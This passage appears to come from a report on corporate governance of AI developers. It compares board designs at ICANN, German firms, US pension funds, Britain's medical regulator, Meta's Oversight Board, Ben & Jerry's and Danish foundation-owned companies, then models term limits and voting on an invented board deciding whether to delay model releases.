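The bankers may value their seats for reasons other than the vote. Adams, in *Good News for Some Banks*, compared how companies' share prices moved when one of their people won election to a Reserve Bank's board. Banks' shares rose about 1% more than expected, while other companies' shares fell about 0.6%. The New York board's Class A directors were more likely to attend when staff were reporting on the financial sector or the economy. Banks with a director on a Reserve Bank's board were also less likely to receive a severe enforcement action. Adams treats this last result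 as suggestive, because banks that win seats may differ from others in ways that also affect how supervisors treat them.

If banks gain mainly from information and contacts, taking away one vote does little to reduce that gain. After a similar reform at an AI developer, an investor's director could still see the test results and lobby colleagues before a release. That might be acceptable if the aim is only to stop the investor from deciding the result, but it would be a poor way to limit what the investor learns in board meetings.

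### Voice without a vote at ICANN

The board of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has 16 voting directors and four non-voting liaisons. The liaisons come from committees of governments, security experts and operators of the internet's root servers, and from the organization that writes many of the internet's technical standards. They attend meetings, join the debate and, under conditions the board sets, receive directors' papers.

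A group in this position can prevail against a commercial interest, as ICANN's security committee did in a dispute over "dotless" domains. In February 2012, the committee advised against web addresses made of a single word, such as "search" with no ".com" after it, because existing software might treat them as the names of computers on a local network. Google later asked to run ".search" as a dotless domain. In August 2013, a committee of ICANN's board prohibited dotless domains.

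The security committee's liaison may have had little effect on the result. The committee's written advice was public, another group of internet engineers had given a similar warning, and a study that ICANN commissioned had also found serious risks. Directors who allowed dotless domains would have had to explain why they were rejecting the advice of all these experts.

Governments have a stronger right than the security committee. If ICANN's board wants to act against full-consensus advice from the governments' committee, it must give its reasons and try to find a compromise. Since 2016, the board has also needed a 60% vote, or ten of its 16 directors, to reject such advice. The governments' liaison still has no vote, but the governments' joint advice can defeat a proposal that nine directors support. Their formal power comes from this rule, not from the liaison's presence at meetings, just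 as Kolter's power over releases at OpenAI comes from the committee he chairs.

ICANN has also made the opposite change. In 2010, the committee that represents ordinary internet users gave up its non-voting liaison and gained the right to choose a voting director. Comparing the board's decisions before and after would not easily show how much a vote adds to the right to speak, because one vote in 16 rarely decides a result, and any change could be due to the new director being a different person from the old liaison.

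### Worker directors who can't win alone

Some board members have votes but belong to a permanent minority. In Germany, shareholders and workers elect separate groups of directors to many companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the executives. At smaller stock corporations with worker directors, workers elect a third of the board, so the shareholders' directors win every vote if they stay united.

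Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used a change in German law to test whether giving workers board seats makes a difference. Until August 1994, almost all German stock corporations, apart from small family-owned ones, had to give workers a third of the seats. The government then dropped the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while existing ones had to keep their worker directors. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades.

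The three economists compared stock corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after it. Older companies may differ from younger ones for other reasons, so the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, a legal form that the reform did not affect. A difference that appeared only among the stock corporations was probably due to the worker directors.

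Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had more buildings and equipment, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their production. This is the opposite of what a common theory predicted, which was that owners would be less willing to build a new factory if workers could use their board seats to demand a share of its profits. The companies did not pay clearly higher wages for similar workers, and there was no clear effect on profits.

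The Banzhaf measure gives worker directors no power when they face a united majority, but the German findings show that it can leave out much of their influence. Jäger and colleagues suggest that worker directors may bargain over investment, or that regular contact helps owners and workers trust each other. A director who expects to lose the vote can still ask for figures that management would rather not discuss, and warn colleagues how the staff will react.

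That is encouraging for a trust that has chosen only three of seven directors, but worker directors have support that a trust's directors may lack. They speak for employees who can strike, and many German companies also have works councils with their own legal rights. Shareholders' directors may listen to them because a dispute would be expensive. An independent safety researcher who objects to a release has no such leverage unless the staff are willing to act, as OpenAI's were in 2023.

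The investment result also comes from fairly small companies in one country. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that worker representation generally has no effect or a small positive one. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers' representatives little real authority. Minority seats can influence a company's decisions, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect.

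### Pension boards and the trouble with "unelected"

US public pension funds provide better evidence about who should fill a seat, because their boards mix members chosen in different ways. A teachers' fund might have a state treasurer serving ex officio, a state senator appointed by the governor, a retired teacher elected by other teachers, and a local banker appointed from the general public.

Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, asked how the mix of board members affects a fund's private equity investments, which include buyouts, venture capital and real estate. These investments suit the question because each has a clear starting year, which makes it possible to identify the board responsible. The data in Andonov and colleagues' 2019 slides cover 212 funds and 13,559 investments made between 1990 and 2011.

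The study used pension plan members who had been appointed to the board as its baseline. It estimated how yearly returns after fees differed when another group held a larger share of the seats. The figures below are for a share ten percentage points larger, or one more seat in ten.

| Group with one more seat in ten | How its members get their seats | Difference in yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| State or local officials | Appointed by another official | 0.9 percentage points lower |
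| State or local officials | Ex officio | 0.5 points lower |
| Members of the pension plan | Elected by other members | 0.2 to 0.4 points lower |
| Members of the public | Appointed | No better than the baseline |

The baseline group is also unelected, and boards with more of its members did better than boards with more elected ones, so the results for officials don't show that unelected members in general make bad decisions. The label "unelected" also fits the ex officio members badly, because some of them, such as state treasurers, often have to win a public election to get the job that comes with the seat. A rule that took votes from everyone the plan's members had not elected would have excluded some of the people associated with the best returns.

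### Why officials' boards earned less

Andonov and colleagues tested three explanations: political favoritism, personal gain and lack of expertise.

Favoritism explains part of the gap. Boards with more officials put more money into funds based in their own state, particularly in venture capital and real estate, where politicians can claim to be creating jobs. They also chose smaller private equity funds, with fewer other investors and managers with shorter track records. According to the 2019 slides, these choices account for about half of the officials' shortfall. One example is Blue Chip, a Cincinnati venture capital firm whose only investors appear to have been Ohio pension funds and one other fund. Its five funds lost an average of 0.2% a year.

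There is also some evidence of personal gain. For a $10 billion fund, an extra $100,000 in campaign contributions from the finance industry to politicians on its board was associated with a yearly return 0.24 percentage points lower. Contributions are not bribes, and this pattern does not show that any particular donor bought an investment. But a few cases were plainly corrupt. Paul Silvester, a former Connecticut treasurer, took bribes to direct pension money to certain private equity funds. Connecticut put $27.5 million into one of them and got back about 8% of it.

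Silvester had an MBA and had worked as an investment banker, and a lack of financial experience does not explain the lower returns of officials in general either. Andonov and colleagues collected the biographies of 1,185 board members at 46 of the largest funds, and found that officials' boards still underperformed after accounting for their experience. Lack of financial experience did explain most of the weaker results of elected plan members. Training or expert advice might therefore help an elected teacher, but would do much less to change the decisions of an official who wants to please donors.

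The pattern is unlikely to have arisen because funds with poor returns invited politicians onto their boards to rescue them. Most states settled who sits on these boards long before the funds invested much in private equity. Texas, for instance, fixed the composition of its teachers' fund board in 1974. The results held when the researchers left out the 37 funds that had changed their boards and, in the 2016 draft, when they compared only funds in the same state. Changing a fund's board also affected its returns. In 2005, Ohio's teachers' fund removed two ex officio seats and added three for appointed members of the public, a reform that both abolished seats and changed the appointer.

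The study measures the makeup of whole boards, not how individual members voted, and a high return is a much clearer goal than a safe release. Its most useful lesson for AI developers is to ask what an appointer wants. Trustees who appoint board members but have no financial stake do not have a politician's reasons to favor donors or local firms, but they may have other motives, such as staying on good terms with the founders. Members of these pension boards also receive little or no pay, and Andonov and colleagues point out that this gives them little incentive to search hard for the best investments. Unpaid or poorly paid overseers of an AI developer might likewise examine its test results less carefully.

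### From elected doctors to an appointed council

Doctors used to elect most members of Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors and can strike them off, but they now elect none.

| Council from | Doctors elected by doctors | Appointed doctors | Lay members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 54 | 25 | 25 | 104 |
| 2003 | 19 | 2 | 14 | 35 |
| 2009 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
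| 2013 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) stopped having elected members mainly because of a series of scandals, above all that of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered about 250 of his patients. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in December 2004 that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. She thought members who depended on doctors' votes would find it hard to take decisions that doctors disliked, and recommended that elected doctors no longer have a majority. In 2007, the government went further and proposed that an independent body appoint every member, with at least as many lay people as doctors. The new council took office in January 2009.

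Here the elected members had the conflict of interest, because they regulated the people who elected them. The Federal Reserve's Class A directors were in a similar position. An AI developer whose employees elected a director could have a milder form of the problem if many employees owned stock and wanted a launch to go ahead.

The clearest change under the appointed council was revalidation, a regular check on whether each doctor is still fit to practise. The GMC had been planning it since the late 1990s. Smith criticized the GMC's plan as too weak to catch bad doctors, and the government postponed the launch due in 2005. Revalidation finally began in December 2012, when none of the doctors on the council had been elected by other doctors.

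That does not prove that the appointed council was stricter. Ministers wanted revalidation too, and Parliament had changed the law. Another important reform came before the appointed council, when elected doctors still had a majority. In May 2008, the GMC began to decide disputed facts in disciplinary cases on the balance of probabilities instead of beyond reasonable doubt. The government had already announced the change. Outside pressure may therefore have mattered more than who was on the council.

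A stricter regulator can also make mistakes. In January 2018, the General Medical Council (GMC) persuaded the High Court to strike off Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care. Many doctors protested that she had been working in an understaffed hospital, and the Court of Appeal reversed the decision that August. Counting how many doctors the GMC struck off before and after its council elections ended in 2009 would therefore not show whether its decisions had improved. The same reform also cut the council's size and raised the share of lay members, so even a real improvement could not be credited to the end of elections alone.

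### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given the final say on some decisions to remove or keep individual Facebook and Instagram posts to the Oversight Board, an outside body separate from the company's own board. Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members, but the Oversight Board now largely controls its own membership. Members serve three-year terms and can stay for up to nine years. A trust that Meta funded pays them. Meta has promised to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Oversight Board's advice on general policy.

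*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposes a similar body for AI developers. It would publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. Its funding would be irrevocable, and its members would serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The paper criticizes Anthropic's trust for its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms.

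Both writers are members of the Oversight Board, so they have an interest in presenting it as a success, and wider use of the model would add to its standing. They acknowledge that it is far from perfect. They report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta adopted about 75% in whole or in part. The 75% figure comes from the Board's own count, which treats a minor change of wording the same as a major change of policy and includes recommendations that Meta might have carried out anyway.

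Publishing decisions would help outsiders judge a board's influence more than any other part of the proposal. For example, a published ruling on one of the delays requested by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would show which model was involved, why the committee wanted the delay and how the company responded. Some details would have to stay secret, since describing how a model could help make a weapon might itself be dangerous.

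The Oversight Board's rulings on Meta posts are a limited guide to AI releases. Meta can usually restore a post it wrongly removed, but a developer can't recall a model whose weights it has published. The board allows up to 90 days for a standard case, which would be a long delay for a company racing its competitors, though it can handle urgent cases within 30 days. A ruling against Meta usually costs the company very little, whereas blocking a major model could cost a developer billions of dollars and give it a strong reason to change the rules.

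Meta has also kept its promise to its Oversight Board while making its largest decisions alone. In January 2025, the company ended its US fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The board, whose binding power covers individual posts, had no vote on either change. That April, it criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

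## Boards that choose their own successors: Ben & Jerry's and foundation-owned companies

Meta's Oversight Board largely picks its own members but has no say over how Meta runs its business. The independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's also picked their own successors, and could block some commercial decisions. That arrangement lasted about 20 years before it broke down over sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Two legal scholars see a similar danger at OpenAI. In Denmark, by contrast, foundations whose boards no investor elects have long controlled some of the country's largest companies.

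### The board Unilever accepted in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. Unilever agreed to give the company an independent board to secure the deal.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, describes how the Ben & Jerry's board worked. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected one another by majority vote and could lose their seats only at the request of a majority of their own group.

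The board was responsible for the company's social mission, its charitable giving and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and staff. The directors could therefore block some actions, but they needed people who worked for Unilever's chief executive to carry out their own plans.

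The directors say this was enough to save a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The chief executive proposed closing it in 2008, but the board objected that this would conflict with the social mission, and Unilever kept it open. The board and Unilever often quarrelled, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but the two sides settled their differences in private until 2021.

### The West Bank decision and Unilever's response

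The businessman Avi Zinger had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the West Bank. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license at the end of 2022. The board and Unilever disagreed about the announcement's wording. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a line saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Fried and Reiter argue that the board had in effect chosen to leave Israel, because Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in particular places.

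At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names, although the directors had wanted to end sales in the West Bank.

The directors sued Unilever a week later. The two sides settled that December, and Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. A later amendment added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. In November 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and censored Ben & Jerry's statements.

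On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second case and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave the Class I directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. Unilever had promised the company an independent board, but the board's members could not enforce much of that promise in court. Castel let them challenge new rules on who could serve.

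### Did a nine-year limit renew the board or remove opponents?

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new listed company, Magnum. A week later, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on board service. The limit counted past years of service, so it disqualified three directors at once. The chair, Anuradha Mittal, had served since 2007 and left immediately. FoodNavigator's *Ben and Jerry's removes three board members following introduction of new rules* (2025) reported that Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson would leave at the end of the year.

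By late January six of the eight directors had left, leaving the two linked to the parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Three of the six left because of the term limit, and the other three left after refusing to sign Magnum's code of conduct.

Magnum presents all this as routine. In announcing the limit, Ben & Jerry's cited its parent group's own practice and standard governance codes. A Magnum spokesperson told Fortune that three directors had made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign the code, and that it was "nonsensical" to say Magnum had dismantled the board (*They ain't got no soul*, 2026). Magnum has also sued Mittal, alleging that she created a toxic culture, appointed friends to the board over independent candidates, and channeled about $350,000 from the company's charitable foundation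 to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the claims part of a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights (*Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, Claims Journal, 2026).

The directors call it a purge. Earlier that December, Mittal had said she would not resign and had described the attempt to remove her as a way to "undermine the authority of the board itself", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026, saying that Magnum had stopped funding it. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reported that Magnum said at the time it was committed to continuing the funding. In July the Foundation announced that it would close by the end of the year.

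Nine years is an ordinary limit, and Mittal had served twice that long. A board that picks its own members arguably needs a limit more than other boards do, because no election can end a long tenure. But the way Magnum applied the rule supports the directors' account. Its limit took effect at once, days after the chair had refused to step down, whereas India's did not count past service.

Who picks the successors matters even more. If the remaining Class I directors had filled the empty seats, the limit would have brought in new people without changing who controlled the board. Instead, Magnum reportedly blocked a director they had chosen, Chris Miller, and planned to appoint a new chair who would select the others. Three new independent directors joined in August 2026, with backgrounds that include civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three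 board members to boost social mission*). They may be as committed to the social mission as the people they replaced, but the owner now has far more influence over a board that was meant to restrain it.

### The argument that guardians can do too much

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to criticize the boards of AI developers. They call people in the Class I directors' position "self-appointed mission guardians". Their argument runs as follows:

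1. A company can measure profit, but it can't measure a goal such as benefiting humanity. It therefore can't reward guardians for achieving it.
2. Investors can't replace the guardians, who answer only to themselves.
3. Guardians without rewards or supervision may do too little. Founders, investors and employees who own stock all press for growth, and nothing pushes the guardians to resist.
4. For the same reasons, nothing stops guardians from doing too much. They may pursue their own view of the mission at great cost to investors.
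5. When they do too much, they may also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".

Other legal scholars had already made the third point. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, concluded that a slide toward profit may be inevitable. Fried and Reiter add that guardians can also do too much. Their evidence is that this happened at both companies where investors could not remove the guardians. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, but their attempt led to the sales becoming permanent. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned and most of them left. Several researchers known for caring about safety left later.

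Fried and Reiter make an exception for Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust came with a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of stockholders end the arrangement. They argue that fear of the switch should keep the trust's directors from acting unreasonably, but accept that it also weakens the trust's ability to protect the public. Their paper predates Anthropic's listing. Under the later rules that NPR described, using the switch, which was meant to protect investors, requires the co-founders' agreement.

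Fried and Reiter don't expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The new directors were presumably chosen partly because they seemed likely to behave differently, and competitors have caught up, which reduces the public benefit of holding OpenAI back. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over decades, because nobody can predict who will hold the seats. The Ben & Jerry's directors of 2000 had served quietly on its earlier board, but their successors fought Unilever over the West Bank.

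### How strong is the evidence?

Two failures among three companies is a very small sample, and the count depends on a narrow definition, which covers only companies that had outside investors and a mission understood from the start to conflict sharply with those investors' interests. It excludes Mozilla, Patagonia and the German engineering group Bosch, which have guardians but no such investors.

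The news agency Reuters might also belong on the list. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special share to a company run by trustees whom investors don't choose. The share let the trustees outvote all other shareholders to protect Reuters's editorial independence. The trustees have never caused a crisis like OpenAI's. In 2007 they agreed to let the Thomson family take control, despite a rule that capped any one shareholder's stake at 15%. If Reuters counts, its trustees seem either to have given way or never to have faced a serious conflict.

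The harm to Unilever's investors is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in July 2021 and that its chief executive later announced his retirement. But Unilever released disappointing results that month and warned that rising commodity prices would cut its margins. The chief executive's retirement followed a failed attempt to buy a large consumer health business. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of stock, less than a tenth of 1% of Unilever's value. The boycott dispute certainly led to expensive lawsuits and took up management time, but nobody has shown how much of the $10 billion loss it caused.

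At both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, others overruled the directors. The West Bank sales became permanent because Unilever had the power to transfer the business to Zinger, and OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The directors were insulated from dismissal but couldn't control what happened next. One could therefore conclude that such boards need more power, or at least a better understanding of the limits of the power they have. Fried and Reiter mention this possibility in a footnote, and also that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

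It is also debatable whether the Ben & Jerry's directors defeated their own mission. Zinger would probably have kept selling in the West Bank if the directors had done nothing. After the transfer, Ben & Jerry's said it would no longer profit from sales in Israel. A director who objected to taking part in those sales might regard that as a partial success. At OpenAI, directors had several motives for dismissing Altman, so his return doesn't show that safety got worse. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members investors also can't remove, has since formally delayed two models without a comparable crisis.

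Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. His involvement is a reason to check the paper's account of that dispute against the other side's court filings, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

These objections don't refute the weaker version of Fried and Reiter's claim, that directors who answer to nobody can misjudge their strength and provoke a fight they can't win. Neither company's history shows how often that happens.

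### Danish companies controlled by foundations

A Danish enterprise foundation is a nonprofit that has no owners and controls a business. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose board chooses most of its own members, owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk's shares and holds about 77% of its votes. The Carlsberg Foundation has similarly controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the 19th century, but the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, not the board, appoints the foundation's directors.

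Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have estimated that a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies. But founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so some of the difference must exist because these companies were already more likely to survive.

Studies have also generally found foundation-owned companies to be about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. To find out why, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies in a 2021 paper. Companies did better when there was more "managerial distance", meaning that the foundation's directors were separate from the company's managers and judged the business as an outside owner would. By that standard, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a bad design.

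Fried and Reiter accept that foundation ownership works well at Novo Nordisk but don't think this should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Danish foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research and other good causes. It can't fund much unless the company makes money, so its interests mostly match those of other shareholders. But OpenAI's mission may require giving up a profitable product. On this view, the trouble at Ben & Jerry's came from pairing directors who pick their own successors with a goal that investors didn't share. The Danish record is good evidence that a self-perpetuating body can oversee a business for decades, but not that it will sacrifice profit for safety.

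### How Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board in 2025

Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value after mid-2024, as the US company Eli Lilly overtook it in obesity drugs. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run the company, began attending its board meetings as a non-voting observer.

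The foundation then asked for a much larger change to the board than the directors would accept. On October 21 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. They were all the shareholder-elected directors except the head of the foundation's investment company. At a special meeting on November 14, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, and the foundation had enough votes to decide the result.

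The foundation replaced most of the board less than four weeks after the announcement, far faster than Anthropic's trust filled its seats. Sørensen's months as an observer also show that the influence of someone without a vote depends heavily on who backs them. Lund's board could have voted down any proposal Sørensen supported, but Sørensen led the foundation, which could replace the board's members.

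The episode also shows a weakness of foundation control, since the other shareholders could not have stopped the change even if they had all opposed it. The foundation also gave up some of the distance from the company that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with good results when it made its own chair the company's chair. The dispute was about sales and strategy, so it is little evidence of whether the foundation would act as quickly over a dangerous drug.

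### Votes with and without money at stake

| Body | Who chooses its members | Main power over the company | Financial stake | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Mostly its own board | About 77% of the votes | About 28% of the shares | Danish authorities |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | Appoints every director of the PBC; can halt releases | About 26% of the shares | State attorneys general and, slightly, other shareholders |
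| Anthropic's trust | Its own trustees | Elects the Class T directors | Almost none | The founders, with other voters' support |
| Ben & Jerry's Class I directors, until 2025 | The directors themselves | Could block some uses of the brand | None | The owner, through its control of operations |

Fried and Reiter found that the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation lets holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the OpenAI Foundation remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period. But the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements, so they think this power has little practical effect.

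A foundation that owns shares loses money when the company does badly. That gives its directors a reason to study the accounts, replace weak managers and worry about a scandal that could ruin the business. It also gives them a reason to approve a profitable release whose risks fall mainly on other people. Fried and Reiter expect this to affect OpenAI's directors, even though the directors must ignore money when they decide on safety, because a more valuable stake gives them more to donate to causes they choose.

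Anthropic's trustees lose no money if a delay lowers the share price, so they are freer to ask for a delay. Morley and colleagues gave the trust a right to request information and resources from the company, which helps trustees who want to investigate. But the trust also gains no money from good oversight.

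## Choosing a reform and checking whether it worked

A reform should address the fault found in the board's records. If directors are independent but learn about dangerous test results too late, replacing them with other independent directors won't help. Every remedy has drawbacks, and people who dislike it will look for a way around it.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
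| Directors depend on the chief executive | Have someone else choose them | The new selector may know less about the business and has interests of its own | The chief executive privately suggests names to the selector |
| Members have served too long | Limit terms | The board loses people who remember earlier mistakes | The board grants exceptions, or former members return as advisers |
| A member has a financial interest in the decision | Recusal, or loss of the vote | Fewer people decide, and ties become more likely | The member lobbies colleagues before the meeting or never declares the interest |
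| Directors know too little | Staff of their own, direct access to test results and required notice of incidents | Salaries, engineers' time and a greater risk of leaks | Managers classify incidents as minor or send too much paper to read |
| Outsiders can't see what the board did | Publish votes and delays | Directors may speak less freely, and details may help attackers | Directors settle the matter by phone and vote unanimously |

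### Matching the remedy to the fault

Dependence on the chief executive is easy to confuse with stale membership, because a director who has served for 14 years and always agrees with the chief executive shows signs of both. Start dates help to distinguish the two problems, because a director who joined before the chief executive doesn't owe him the seat. If directors do owe him their seats, new ones chosen the same way will probably agree with him too.

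Recusal, where a member steps out of a single decision, suits an occasional conflict of interest, while loss of the vote suits a conflict that comes up every time. Either rule can leave too few members to decide if many have conflicts. Sam Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. *Not For Private Gain* reports that David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, and that a majority of OpenAI's directors have ties to its business or its industry. Excluding all of these directors from every release decision could leave the board without a quorum. A narrower rule might exclude only members whose wealth the decision would change by more than a set amount, as judged by an outside lawyer.

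Better information is often the easiest remedy to adopt, because nobody has to give up a seat or a vote. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four outside organizations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and can talk to the engineers responsible. Since OpenAI has accepted that some outsiders can see such material, its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has no known staff of its own, could ask for the same access for a few people who report only to the committee.

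Incident notices need a definition of "incident" that managers can't easily narrow. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The SSC may have heard about more of them than the public did. But if managers decide which incidents are serious enough to report, directors could hear about as small a share as the public did.

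Publication rules can also leave a company a lot of control. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A board could adopt a similar rule for its own decisions, disclosing every delay and how long it lasted, and stating when it has left out the reasons.

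### How quickly a term limit changes who controls the board

A term limit creates vacancies, and whoever fills them gradually gains control of the board. Suppose a board has seven seats with evenly staggered terms, and every member leaves after *L* years. A seat then opens every *L* ÷ 7 years. An appointer who gains the power to fill seats just after one has been filled must wait for four vacancies, or 4*L* ÷ 7 years, to choose a majority.

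| Term limit | A seat opens every | Average service at any time | Time to replace four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 months | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 9 years | 15 months | 4.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 12 years | 21 months | 6 years | 6.9 years |

If the appointer arrives just before a vacancy, the wait is one interval shorter, or about 1.3, 3.9 and 5.1 years. Resignations and deaths would shorten it further.

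Shorter terms bring new members onto a board sooner, but they speed up its capture just as much, because the new members owe their seats to the current appointer. Under a three-year limit, a founder who gained control of appointments could choose a majority in less than two years. Under a nine-year limit, members chosen by the previous appointer would keep their majority for about five years, which would give regulators, courts and shareholders time to react. The slower pace also protects bad boards, because careful trustees who took over from careless ones would have to wait just as long to replace the majority.

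These figures assume that nobody can remove members early or refuse to renew them. An appointer who can dismiss directors at will can replace the majority in weeks, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did. Allowing removal only for cause, as Yoshino and Lemos propose, would prevent this.

Renewable terms often give members less security than a board intends. Suppose a board limits members to nine years, served as three three-year terms. The appointer can decline to renew a member after three years, so it needs only about 1.7 years to choose a new majority, while members it likes can stay for nine. A single nine-year term avoids this and gives members no reason to seek the appointer's approval, though the board can't easily remove a poorly chosen member.

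Splitting the power of appointment slows capture even more. If two bodies take turns filling vacancies under a nine-year limit, the one that goes first gets its fourth member at the seventh vacancy, after nine years. But a limit that counts past service can open several seats on the same day, as it did at Ben & Jerry's. A board can prevent this by phasing in the limit one seat at a time.

### An invented board with three proposed reforms

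An invented AI developer has seven directors. Marsh has been chief executive for six years and has a vote on the board. Ito has been a director for 14 years, eight of them before Marsh took over. A foundation appointed Okafor and Quinn. Shareholders elected the other three directors, all on Marsh's recommendation.

Management can release a model unless a majority of the directors present vote to delay it. The minutes from the past three years record two contested motions to delay. Both failed four to three, with Ito, Okafor and Quinn in favor. Directors received the test results the night before each vote.

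Some campaigners want a ten-year limit on service, which would remove Ito. Some investors want to take away the foundation appointees' votes, because shareholders didn't elect them. A third group wants to take away Marsh's vote on releases. The table shows how the vote would go under each reform if another release divided the board in the same way, assuming that nobody changes sides and that Ito's successor votes with Marsh, who recommended them.

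| Change | Votes for releasing | Votes for delaying | If a delay needs a majority | If a release needs a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Released | Released |
| Ten-year limit removes Ito | 5 | 2 | Released | Released |
| Appointees lose their votes | 4 | 1 | Released | Released |
| Marsh loses his vote | 3 | 3 | Released | Held back |
| Marsh loses his vote and the limit removes Ito | 4 | 2 | Released | Released |

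The board should start by having the testers send their results to every director at least ten days before a launch. This takes little effort, and directors who have time to question the evidence may change their minds. The board should then require its own approval for high-risk releases and have Marsh make his case and leave the room before the vote. Ito should stay on the board, and when Ito eventually leaves, someone other than Marsh should choose the successor.

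The reform would let three directors hold back a model, and they might be wrong. Ito and the appointees may have misjudged both of the earlier releases, and a delay could send customers to a competitor. Management could also avoid the vote by calling a new model an update. To prevent that, the rule could apply to any model whose test results cross a set threshold, and any two directors could call a vote on a model that management has classified as a minor update.

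The opposite advice would apply if Ito had sided with Marsh. Both motions would then have failed by five votes to two, and removing Marsh's vote would still leave a four-to-two majority for release. In that case a term limit would be worthwhile, provided that someone other than Marsh filled the seat. If the successor agreed with the appointees, the vote would be three to three, and the model would stay inside the company.

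### Why counting delays rarely settles the matter

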